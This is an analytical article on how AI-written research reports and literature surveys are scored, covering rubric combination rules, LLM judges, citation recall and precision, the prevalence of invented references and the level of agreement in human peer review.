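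A leaf gets 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each node above it gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below, and the value at the top of the tree is the final score. If a leaf makes up half of a branch, and the branch makes up a quarter of the total, the leaf is worth an eighth of the score. Dividing a branch into more leaves does not increase the branch's weight. PaperBench grades code and results rather than prose, but the format has spread. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, uses a version that grades only code.

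The combination rule can strongly affect what a score measures, as in a more recent benchmark, *DRBench Pro*. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia links to build a tree of related facts around each of 48 topics, then cut the trees into 144 research questions. Each question has about 306 yes/no items, one for each link a report might cover. About 80% of the items are three links from the topic and only 3% are one link away, so a simple count mostly measures how many remote details a report contains.

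Three experts rated 72 reports on 12 of the questions, and Huang and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from three rules for combining the same yes/no verdicts. The simple count had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. Giving the three distances equal weight raised it to 0.72, and the benchmark's own formula reached 0.83. That formula is the geometric mean of two scores, breadth and depth. Breadth counts every major research direction equally. Depth gives most weight to the directions that a report covers best, and reduces the credit for details when the report leaves out the fact connecting them to the topic. With only six reports per question, the exact correlations are uncertain, but a difference of 0.23 from the combination rule alone is large.

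### SurGE's Content Quality Score

*SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written literature surveys, includes a Content Quality Score. GPT-4o grades each section of a survey separately. Its instructions list five criteria: the section should read smoothly, follow a clear logic, avoid redundancy, describe things clearly and contain no errors. GPT-4o gives each section a single score from 0 to 5, and the survey's score is the average over all sections.

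GPT-4o gives each section one score for all five criteria, whereas an analytic rubric would score each criterion separately. How much each criterion counts therefore depends on GPT-4o. Averaging the section scores then gives a two-paragraph section the same weight as a ten-page one.

Su and colleagues score each section separately because a whole survey may be too long for the model. The judge therefore cannot detect faults that appear only in the survey as a whole. Two sections can explain the same method in nearly the same words and both get full marks for avoiding redundancy. One section can call a technique unreliable while another recommends it. A survey can also use a term in section 2 and not define it until section 6, or leave out half of its field, without any section losing points. SurGE has separate measures for headings and references, which can reveal missing topics or a strange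 order, but they don't check whether sections repeat or contradict one another.

The scores are also close together, with all six systems in the study between 4.56 and 4.93. If nine sections of a survey scored 5 and one scored 1, the survey would average 4.60. That one bad section would lower the average by 0.40, which is more than the 0.37 gap between the best and worst systems. The highest score went to surveys that GPT-4o wrote from retrieved papers, and GPT-4o was also the judge.

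To check the score against human judgement, doctoral researchers in computer science ranked four surveys on each topic, three by AI systems and one by people. The rank correlation between their rankings and the score was 0.88, but it fell to 0.70 without the human-written surveys. Much of the agreement therefore came from telling human surveys from AI ones, which is easier than comparing AI systems. For the AI surveys alone, Kendall's tau was 0.59. If there were no ties, this means the score and the researchers put about 80% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

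### How many levels should a scale have?

Scores often bunch together when a scale has many points but describes few of them. For SciSage, Shi, Kou and colleagues first tried another group's prompt, which asked an LLM judge to rate language and style out of 100. Most surveys got similar, high scores. The researchers then switched to a 10-point rubric and multiplied the results by ten, and the scores spread out much more.

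A wider spread is useful only if the better texts get the higher scores, and the comparison doesn't test that. Random scores would spread out even more. The wording of the prompt changed along with the scale, so the number of points may not have caused the wider spread. Elsewhere in the study, scores bunched together even with fewer levels. With AutoSurvey's five-level rubrics, all four systems scored at least 99 out of 100 for relevance, and two of the three systems with a structure score got 100. The top descriptions in those rubrics are probably too easy for current systems to meet.

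The shortest scale has two verdicts, yes and no. In a study of checklists, Sharma and colleagues compared it with the three verdicts described above. Nine people and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded 303 reports. The study measured agreement between the judges and the people with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. F1 combines how often the judge matches the human graders when it gives a verdict with how often it gives that verdict when they do, and a score of 1 is perfect. The judges' macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

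Most of this gain comes from how the scores were calculated. Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" in the judges' three-way verdicts, rather than asking the judges a yes/no question. This removes every disagreement between those two verdicts. Having fewer categories also makes it easier to agree by chance. A judge that guessed at random, using each verdict as often as the human graders did, would have a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. That is a rise of 17 points, compared with an average rise of about 19 in the study. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the average still improves, but by less, from 0.32 to 0.46.

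Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they merged verdicts this way for DRBench Pro. Macro F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.63 to 0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's much larger gain suggests that some models have particular trouble with the middle category. However, merging gives a report that half meets a condition the same score as one that ignores it. In the ResearchRubrics tests, this lowered the three systems' scores by six to eight points but did not change their ranking.

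### More detail or better-informed graders?

Breaking a rubric into finer items should leave less to a grader's discretion. To test this, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, had five LLM judges score 45 research reports in four ways. First the judges gave each report one overall score. Next they scored broad dimensions, such as analytical soundness. Then they used the same 101 fine-grained items for every report. Finally they used those items together with guidance that a subject expert had written for each task, which lists the content an adequate report should include as checkable statements. Two experts in the relevant field also rated every report.

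| What the judges used | Average correlation with experts | Krippendorff's alpha among the judges |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Fine-grained items | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Fine-grained items and expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The fine-grained items did not help, but the drop in correlation from 0.66 to 0.64 is too small to show that they did harm, because the correlations varied far more than that between judges. Alpha fell earlier, when the judges moved from one overall score to several dimensions. It may have fallen because averages over many scores tend to lie close together, so a constant difference in strictness between two judges lowers alpha more. Consistent with this explanation, the judges agreed with the experts more often about pairs of reports (77%, up from 68%) even as their alpha fell.

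Expert guidance made the largest difference on both measures. A judge given only the general items is instructed to look for gaps in the reasoning, but may lack the subject knowledge to recognise them. The guidance supplies part of that knowledge. Even with it, the alpha of 0.55 is well below the usual threshold of 0.80, and the correlation of 0.73 is below the 0.81 between experts.

An experiment on health questions also suggests that a rubric helps most when it is specific to the task. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had several LLM judges choose between a doctor's answer to a question and a deliberately bad one. The judges did best with criteria doctors had written for that question. Five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, produced many ties because the judges rated both answers as meeting them. However, the test favours specific criteria because a model wrote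 the bad answers by following the rubrics for other questions. Many of these answers probably missed the point of the question, which specific criteria would easily catch.

### Who writes the rubric?

Good rubrics take experts a long time to write. Each one in PaperBench took several weeks of work with an author of the original paper, and ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours to build, or over an hour per condition. The experts' qualifications vary. In a few projects, scientists set the conditions for AI follow-ups to their own papers. In ResearchRubrics, an expert is someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is good at designing tasks, not a specialist in the subject of the question. The people who wrote DEER's guidance had at least a master's degree in the field or equivalent expertise.

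The cost of writing criteria by hand has led researchers to try having models write them, especially now that developers also need many rubrics to train models. The early results were poor. When Sharma and colleagues had an LLM add qualifications and examples to their human-written conditions, agreement between judges and people, measured with two possible verdicts, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, barely better than guessing. They think the rewriting changed what the conditions meant. Short examples added by people raised agreement by one to three points.

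Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics written by a model with rubrics written by people. The model was Qwen3-14B, which is small by current standards. Most of the questions were about health, but some came from ResearchRubrics. When the model had only the question and general instructions, its rubrics had no close match for 56% of the human criteria. They covered urgency and safety in general terms but left out details that a doctor would look for. Scores from these rubrics had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with scores from the doctors' rubrics. Giving the model human rubrics for similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55, though the new rubrics were more repetitive.

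One of the rubrics that Dhole and Agichtein print has a more basic fault. It grades answers to a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post, with five criteria that add points and five that subtract them. The criteria that subtract points should describe mistakes, but the model worded them as good behaviour. For example, an answer loses five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Each set of criteria adds up to 17 points, so an answer that does everything right scores 0, and one that gives all the right advice but also makes every mistake gets full marks. Similar errors in other rubrics would explain why the model's rubrics gave doctors' answers an average score of −0.04, compared with 0.37 from the human rubrics. Testing each rubric on a few answers of known quality would catch this kind of error.

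Another approach is to have models write far more criteria than needed and keep only those that judges apply consistently. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten commercial products on each of 104 financial questions, and LLMs wrote 14,450 yes/no items based on those reports. Three LLM judges then applied each item to all ten reports on its question. The researchers kept the 3,687 items on which all three judges agreed for every report. They then removed 1,087 items that gave all ten reports the same result, because these cannot distinguish between the products. Nearly all of these (1,056) were conditions that all ten reports met. The final set has 2,600 items, 18% of the original number.

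They also compared the judges with three financial analysts on a sample of 4,052 verdicts. The judges were unanimous on 3,436 of these, and the analysts were unanimous on 2,867 of the same ones. Where both groups were unanimous, they gave the same answer 98.7% of the time. This is good evidence that people would apply most of the surviving items the same way. Luan and colleagues call the items "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

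The filter does not test whether an item is important, and it probably removes many important ones. Graders can easily agree on whether a report gives a company's debt ratio, but deciding whether it explains why the debt is a problem takes judgement, and reasonable graders will sometimes differ. Requiring agreement on ten reports in a row greatly magnifies such differences. If the judges have a 90% chance of agreeing about an item on any one report, independently of the others, the item has a 35% chance of surviving. If they have an 80% chance, this falls to 11%. When Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times, its verdicts changed most often on items about insight (10.0%) and least often on items about following instructions (6.9%). Items about insight are therefore likely to be under-represented among those that remain.

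The method also has trouble detecting anything that all ten products leave out. The items come from the reports, so a missing analysis is unlikely to become an item. If it does, the second filter removes it because every report fails it.

The pass rates are therefore useful for comparing the ten products but are a poor measure of how good any one of them is. Kimi, the highest-scoring product, met 70% of the items that passed the first filter and 59% of the final set, while Perplexity, the lowest-scoring, met 44% and 22%. The reports and the ranking of the products were the same both times, and the scores fell because Luan and colleagues had removed the items that every report met.

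## Scoring content and references separately

A text can earn high marks for its content while citing papers that do not exist. *InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of generating literature surveys on ten computer-science topics. Three LLM judges scored the surveys from 1 to 5 for coverage, structure and relevance. A plain language model averaged 4.72, and the InsightRAG system, which writes each section from papers it has retrieved, averaged 4.70. But only 55% of the plain model's references matched a real paper, compared with 99.6% of InsightRAG's.

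An author who cites a source asserts that it exists and that it supports the claim. Maxim Topaz and colleagues make this point in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Evaluators therefore need two checks besides the content score. *Reference validity* is the share of a text's references that exist and have the right details, which evaluators can check against a good catalogue. *Citation support* is whether a source backs the claim attached to it, and judging that requires reading the source.

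### Six proposals from ChatGPT

*Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (Ren and Wang, 2025) scored content quality and reference validity separately. ChatGPT-4o wrote 2,000-word proposals on three topics in education research: university students' agency, university teachers' agency, and teachers' identity. For each topic, it wrote one proposal from a single prompt and another after the researchers uploaded ten relevant papers.

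The content score was the mean of marks out of 100 from three commercial tools. Study Fetch grades academic elements such as the research problem, literature review and methodology. QuillBot grades grammar, fluency, clarity and engagement, and Grammarly grades word choice and readability. Ren and Wang then checked every reference by hand, including its author names, title, publisher and page numbers.

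| Proposal | Study Fetch | QuillBot | Grammarly | Content quality | Correct references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student agency, prompt only | 71 | 81 | 92 | 81.33 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Student agency, with papers | 79 | 87 | 94 | 86.67 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Teacher agency, prompt only | 81 | 82 | 92 | 85.00 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Teacher agency, with papers | 82 | 83 | 95 | 86.67 | 7 of 18 (38.89%) |
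| Teacher identity, prompt only | 82 | 81 | 91 | 84.67 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Teacher identity, with papers | 72 | 81 | 92 | 81.67 | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The content scores differ by at most 5.34 points, while the share of correct references ranges from 39% to 100%. The proposal with the lowest share of correct references tied for the highest content score. ChatGPT got 11 of that proposal's 18 references wrong, even though it had ten real papers to draw on.

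Across the six proposals, the correlation between content and reference scores is about −0.36 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.91 to 0.64). This gives no sign that better content goes with better references, but six cases are far too few to show that it goes with worse ones. The reference percentages are also sensitive to single errors, since one more among the second proposal's five references would have lowered its score from 80% to 60%. "Incorrect" covers both invented sources and real ones with a wrong detail, so a score of 40% on ten references could mean six fabrications or six wrong page numbers.

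The content score has its own problems. It averages the three tools' marks as if they were repeated measurements of one quality, but the tools measure different qualities. They also use different ranges. Study Fetch's marks run from 71 to 82, QuillBot's from 81 to 87 and Grammarly's from 91 to 95, so a 90 would be higher than any mark Study Fetch gave and lower than any from Grammarly. Although the tools have equal weights, Study Fetch's marks vary most and account for about 63% of the variance in the average, compared with 14% for Grammarly's. On teacher identity, the average fell by three points when ChatGPT had the papers. That drop comes entirely from Study Fetch, which took off ten points, while QuillBot's mark stayed the same and Grammarly's rose by one.

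The two metrics are also not fully separate, because Study Fetch's criteria include references. Yet its marks did not reflect the errors that Ren and Wang found. It gave 82 to the proposal in which 39% of the references were correct and 72 to one whose references were all correct.

### How objective is the scheme?

Ren and Wang present their metrics as an objective alternative to human evaluation, which they describe as subjective and labour-intensive. Software does have advantages. It is cheap and fast, and its marks do not vary with fatigue or with who reads the proposal. Another researcher with the same version of the tools could repeat the scoring.

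These advantages concern consistency, but a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. The scheme also still depends on human judgement, because the companies decided what their tools would reward, and Ren and Wang chose these three and weighted them equally. No person graded the proposals' content, so there is no evidence that the proposal with 86.67 is better than the one with 81.33. The same proposal could also get a different mark next year, because the companies keep updating the tools, which is partly why Ren and Wang chose them.

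The manual reference check is arguably more objective than the automated content score. Whether a journal published a certain article in a certain year is a matter of fact that anyone can look up.

Ren and Wang also used the scores to improve the proposals, which they call iterative prompting. They gave the tools' marks to ChatGPT, asked it to revise the weak points and scored the new version with the same tools, repeating this until the proposal reached their target standard. All six content scores rose, with the smallest gain from 86.67 to 90.00 and the largest from 81.67 to 90.67. A procedure that continues until the score is high enough will nearly always show a gain. Without an outside reader, the study can't show whether the proposals improved or just got better at scoring well on these tools.

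The researchers showed ChatGPT a guide to correct reference formatting and asked it to check each reference and mark any fabrications. When the result was still wrong, they told it so and asked again. After three rounds, the share of correct references rose from 40% to 80% in the prompt-only proposal on teacher agency and from 80% to 100% in one proposal on student agency. In the other proposal on teacher agency, it rose from 38.89% to 44.4%, or one more correct reference out of 18. Two proposals had no errors to fix, and the remaining one did not improve.

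These gains are more convincing than the gains in content quality, because Ren and Wang checked the references against real publications. But a model can fix an invented reference by replacing it with a real paper that may have nothing to do with the sentence, and they did not check whether the sources supported the claims.

### Citation recall and precision

Most work on AI-written literature surveys does check this, with a method that became popular through AutoSurvey, the system whose rubrics for structure and relevance SciSage borrowed. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSurvey*, give each survey a content score, from those rubrics and a third for coverage, and two citation scores. To calculate the citation scores, an evaluator extracts the survey's claims and has a language model decide whether each claim follows from the papers it cites. Then:

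citation recall = claims that their citations support / all claims

citation precision = citations that contribute to supporting a claim / all citations

A citation counts towards precision if it passes two tests. The claim's citations must support it when taken together, and either this paper must support the claim alone or the other papers must fail to support it without this one. Here is an invented survey with four claims and six citations:

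| Claim | Cites | What the papers support | Claim supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A supports the claim alone; B is irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | C, D | Each supports half of the claim | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | E | E is on the same topic but does not support the claim | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | F | F supports the claim | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and citation precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Paper B lowers precision but not recall, because claim 1 has enough support without it. An uncited claim lowers recall if the evaluator counts it among the claims.

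One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows why citation scores should be reported alongside the content score. When they switched off AutoSurvey's search for papers, so that the model wrote from memory, citation precision fell from 77% to 52%, while the average content score fell only from 4.57 to 4.44 out of 5. A reader who saw only the content scores would have thought the search hardly mattered.

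Surveys by human experts do not get full marks either. On the longest surveys in the study, their citation recall was 86% and their precision 78%, compared with 82% and 77% for AutoSurvey. The shortfall probably comes partly from careless citing and partly from errors by the model that checks whether the cited sources support the claims.

Wang and colleagues also examined 100 of the unsupported claims. In 39% of them, the citation was misplaced, as when a text cites a paper for a regulation that the paper only mentions. Another 10% misrepresented a relevant source. The largest group (51%) overgeneralised a source's conclusion. Overgeneralising is a fault, but it is close to drawing conclusions that no single paper states, which a good survey should do. A system could raise its citation recall by paraphrasing one abstract after another without comparing them, which is another reason to look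 at the content score as well.

Many later systems have adopted these formulas. *SurveyX* (2025) reports citation scores for its own system that are close to those of human experts. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, calculate a content score out of 10 as 0.4 × core quality + 0.2 × writing + 0.4 × depth, and report citation recall and precision separately. Lin and colleagues use the same two citation formulas and add a "verifiable reference rate", the number of references that match a real paper divided by the number of references. Two of the systems appear in several of these studies, with very different results:

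| System | Study | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | Wang and colleagues | 82.3% | 77.4% |
| AutoSurvey | Yang and colleagues | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| AutoSurvey | Lin and colleagues | 27.6% | 25.6% |
| SurveyX | *SurveyX* | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| SurveyX | Yang and colleagues | 19.4% | 12.5% |

The studies covered different topics and used different models to judge support, and Yang and colleagues also replaced the model that wrote the surveys. Each group found that its own system did best among the automatic ones. Citation recall is therefore useful for comparing systems within one study, but a figure of 80% means little unless the reader knows who measured it and how.

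Systems that score well on content can also score well on citations. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DeepSurvey and SurveyForge were the top two on both. But although DeepSurvey's surveys averaged 8.9 out of 10 for core quality, their citations did not support 37% of the claims.

Lin and colleagues' results show that a reference can be real without supporting the claim it is attached to. About 95% of AutoSurvey's references matched real papers, but its citations supported only 28% of its claims. The plain language model had fewer matching references (55%) but more supported claims (44%). A model writing from memory may mostly cite famous papers whose contents it knows well, while a system that searches a database may find real papers but attach them to sentences they do not fit.

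### Overlap with a human reference list

*SurveyEval* by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) uses the same terms differently. Citation recall is the share of a human-written survey's references that the AI survey also cites, and precision is the share of the AI survey's references that appear in the human list. If the human survey has 100 references and the AI survey cites 80 papers, 60 of them from that list, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Neither score depends on the claims the references are attached to, so a survey could copy the human list, attach every paper to the wrong sentence and get 100% on both.

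*SurveyEval* treats low precision as a sign of arbitrary or invented sources, but precision also falls when the AI cites a real, relevant paper that the human authors left out. Such papers are common. Lin and colleagues showed experts 100 papers that their system had found but human-written surveys had not cited, and the experts judged 90 of them to be valid related work.

The recall figures in *SurveyEval* are surprisingly high, at 77% for SurveyX and 91% for ScienceOne. In Lin and colleagues' study, the existing survey-writing systems found no more than 11% of the papers in the human reference lists, and InsightRAG found 41%. One possible explanation is that the systems in *SurveyEval*, which could search the web and were prompted with the exact title of the human survey, found that survey and reused its references. *SurveyEval* does not mention any step to prevent this, whereas Wang and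 colleagues removed the human surveys from the database that AutoSurvey searched.

SurveyX has a citation precision of 78%, 75% or 12.5%, depending on the study. Of the first two figures, one measures support for claims and the other measures overlap with a list, so their similarity doesn't confirm either.

### Four ways for references to fail

A text's references can fail in four main ways, and no single metric detects them all:

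| Failure | Checking each reference by hand | Share matched to a database | Citation recall and precision | Overlap with a human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source is invented | Detects it | Detects it | Detect it only if the evaluator counts a missing source as no support | Lowers precision |
| The source is real but has wrong details | Detects it | Detects it only if the match must be exact | Do not detect it | Usually does not detect it |
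| The source is real but does not support the claim | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Detect it | Does not detect it |
| A key source is missing | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Do not detect it | Lowers recall |

A missing source is the hardest reference error to detect because checks that start from the text's own references cannot find it. An evaluator needs an outside list of sources or a grader who knows the field. A content score for coverage may help, but a judge that does not know the missing paper will not notice its absence.

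An invented source can be hard to distinguish from a real one cited with wrong details. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in 50 AI survey papers, has a category for "chimeric" references. One entry wrongly listed two co-authors, and the same two names appeared again on a paper for which the audit found no record.

### How common are invented references?

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a review of the literature, that language models invented 20% to 91% of the references they produced in experiments between 2023 and 2025. The rates are far lower in papers that researchers post or publish, because many researchers don't use AI to find sources and some who use it check the results.

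Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, and subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, when unmatched titles mostly came from formatting errors or obscure sources. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. They estimate that these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few. About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

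The *Lancet* letter by Topaz and colleagues measures the share of papers with fabricated references. That share rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, give the letter's totals as 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million checked, or one in 24,000. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370.

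The gap arises partly because the *Lancet* total includes 2023 and 2024, when invented references were rarer, and partly because the methods differ. Topaz and colleagues confirmed individual cases and left out references without a database identifier, which many invented ones probably lack. They also estimated how many of their detections were correct but not how many cases they missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Their figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate includes more invented references, but they attribute the whole increase in unmatched titles to AI.

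Neither audit can measure how common invented references are in AI-assisted papers, because nobody knows which papers used AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and found more invented references in the fields that seemed to use AI most (a correlation of 0.44). Topaz and colleagues also name paper mills, which sell fake papers, and deliberate misconduct as possible causes of invented references.

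Computer science conferences show a similar rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Across the computing-education literature, checking by hand confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references.

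Automatic checkers are not yet reliable enough to replace that last step. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had something wrong. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good ones and missed 15 bad ones. In ordinary papers, where invented references are much rarer, false alarms would far outnumber the real cases. At the error rates in this test, RefChecker would catch about 39 of 40 invented references in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

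Many errors arise before the lookup, when software extracts the references from a PDF. These errors can hide fabrications as well as create false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* failed to extract any citations from 16 papers. The later version found 13 fabricated references in the whole collection, and nine of them were in those 16 papers.

### Originality, readability and detectability

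Some evaluators measure other qualities alongside content. Aydin, Karaarslan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Academic Writing*, had 12 models answer questions about digital twins in healthcare and paraphrase the abstracts of 40 papers. They measured originality with iThenticate, which finds text that matches published sources. The share of matching text in the paraphrases ranged from 9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 57% for ChatGPT-4o mini. A low share shows only that the wording is new. Llama's paraphrases had about a third as many words as the original abstracts, so they may have left out much of the content. A text can also plagiarize an idea in new words, and a correct description of a standard method may match many earlier papers.

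Readability matters more for a patient leaflet than for a paper for specialists. Aydin and colleagues measured readability partly with Grammarly, one of the tools that Ren and Wang counted towards content quality.

Detectability, the likelihood that software will label a text as AI-written, does not measure quality. A clear and accurate abstract is no worse for being labelled AI-written. The two detectors also gave very different results for paraphrases by Qwen3 235B, with estimated AI shares of 54% and 95%. A journal with rules about AI use may want this information, but detectability should not affect a score for writing.

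### Apart, averaged or as a pass condition

Averaging content quality with reference validity gives a number that is hard to interpret. The tools rated the writing highly in the proposal on teacher agency that Ren and Wang produced with uploaded papers, but most of its references were wrong. Its average would be 62.8, which looks like mediocre work throughout. Because the reference scores vary so much more than the content scores, the average would also rank the six proposals almost exactly by their references. Content would only break the tie at the top and reverse the order of the bottom two, whose reference scores were nearly the same.

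Whether the cited sources exist is well suited to a pass condition, because good prose does not make up for an invented study and an honest author can easily meet the requirement. Some institutions already apply such a condition. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a large language-technology conference, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers, and the organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers. arXiv has also announced bans for researchers who submit invented references. Because these penalties are severe, a person has to confirm every flagged reference. The condition should cover only existence, since a wrong page number is a reason to correct a paper, not to reject it. Ren and Wang's figures could not be used for this condition, because they do not separate invented references from errors in real ones.

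It is better to report citation support as a separate score, next to a score for human-written texts from the same evaluation. If every claim needed support, the human-written surveys in Wang and colleagues' study would fail along with the AI-written ones. Recall and precision can be combined into one citation score, usually their harmonic mean (F1), because both describe how well the citations fit the claims. Coverage of the literature is a matter of degree and trades off against length and focus, so it can reasonably be part of an averaged content score if the grader can tell what is missing.

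## How well human experts agree on academic writing

Researchers usually test an automated score by comparing it with experts' scores, but experts disagree with one another. They disagree partly because of how a study is run and partly because of differences in what they value in a text.

### Designing a grading study

Raters need to know the field, because those who don't tend to judge what they can, such as grammar and layout, and may miss a false claim that sounds right. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers. Its developers put out an open call for reviewers and chose 88 of the 583 applicants, mainly for their reviewing experience, academic standing and research areas. Only 55 of them submitted a review, and they chose which papers to review. People who choose a paper for its topic may be kinder or harsher than those who are assigned it by chance, so random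 assignment is safer.

Raters then practise on sample texts and compare their scores. This shows where they read the rubric differently, such as on whether a missing citation counts against clarity, before those differences affect the data. But training does not guarantee agreement. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, 19 reviewers of medical reports trained with a detailed manual, yet across 325 reviews they agreed on the overall criterion only 47% of the time on average.

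Blinding hides the author's name so that reputation can't affect the score. At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who could not, according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026). With AI text, hiding the name is not enough, because layout and typing errors can also reveal the source. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) compared one-page research plans by scientists and chatbots. They used the same template for every plan and had ChatGPT correct the scientists' spelling and grammar. The correction removed a clue, but it also meant the "human" plans had some help from AI.

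Each rater should see the texts in a different random order. Otherwise a mediocre text may benefit from following a terrible one, and the same texts are always rated last, when raters are most tired.

Several raters should score each text, or at least a good share of the texts. Without this overlap, researchers cannot calculate reliability, and one generous rater can give a weak paper a passing score. The *FARS* reviewers scored 140 papers on a conference scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, and because no reviewer gave any paper more than a 6, all their reviewers must have given them a 6. If the 6s among the 95 papers had been distributed at random, about one paper would have received a 6 from all its reviewers. The reviews therefore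 give little evidence that the experts agreed on which papers were good enough to accept.

When raters disagree, a study can average their scores, ask another expert to decide or have the raters discuss the text. Discussion can correct a misreading, but a confident rater may also talk the others out of a sound judgement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR 2025 paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied to their reviews and reviewers conferred. The researchers then simulated similar score changes without adding any new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, but the selection got slightly worse: only 57.7% of the chosen papers were among the best 32% in quality, down from 61.3%. Quality in their statistical model means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common.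 Real discussions do add information, so the simulation doesn't prove that they do harm, but it is a good reason to record independent scores first and calculate agreement from those.

### Peer review of human papers

Journal reviewers agreed little about the quality of papers before AI could write them. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34 for a single reviewer, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement, so these averages may be too high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating from three such reviewers has a reliability of 0.61, and a journal would need about 18 reviewers per paper to reach 0.90.

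NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice tested the consistency of its decisions by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The kappas in the table are calculated from the published counts.

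| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa for accept or reject | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The results barely changed, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. In 2021, random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement, so the committees did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed least about which papers were the best. One committee picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Discussion within each committee hardly changed the correlation between the two committees' scores, which was 0.575 beforehand and 0.586 afterwards.

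*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that kappa makes peer review look worse than it is, and recommends alternatives such as Gwet's AC1. Reviewers at the German journal it examined agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. The choice of statistic makes a large difference. For the 2021 NeurIPS decisions, AC1 is 0.65 and kappa is 0.34. But only about half of the papers accepted by one committee were also accepted by the other.

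Newer work estimates disagreement from ordinary review scores, which takes much less work than reviewing papers twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated committees of three reviewers and reproduced the 23% disagreement from 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to first-round scores from ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 in 2027. In the model, the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgements of a paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19 over that period. If new reviewers repeated the 2027 conference, the model implies they would accept only 47% of the papers accepted the first time, compared with 32% under random selection.

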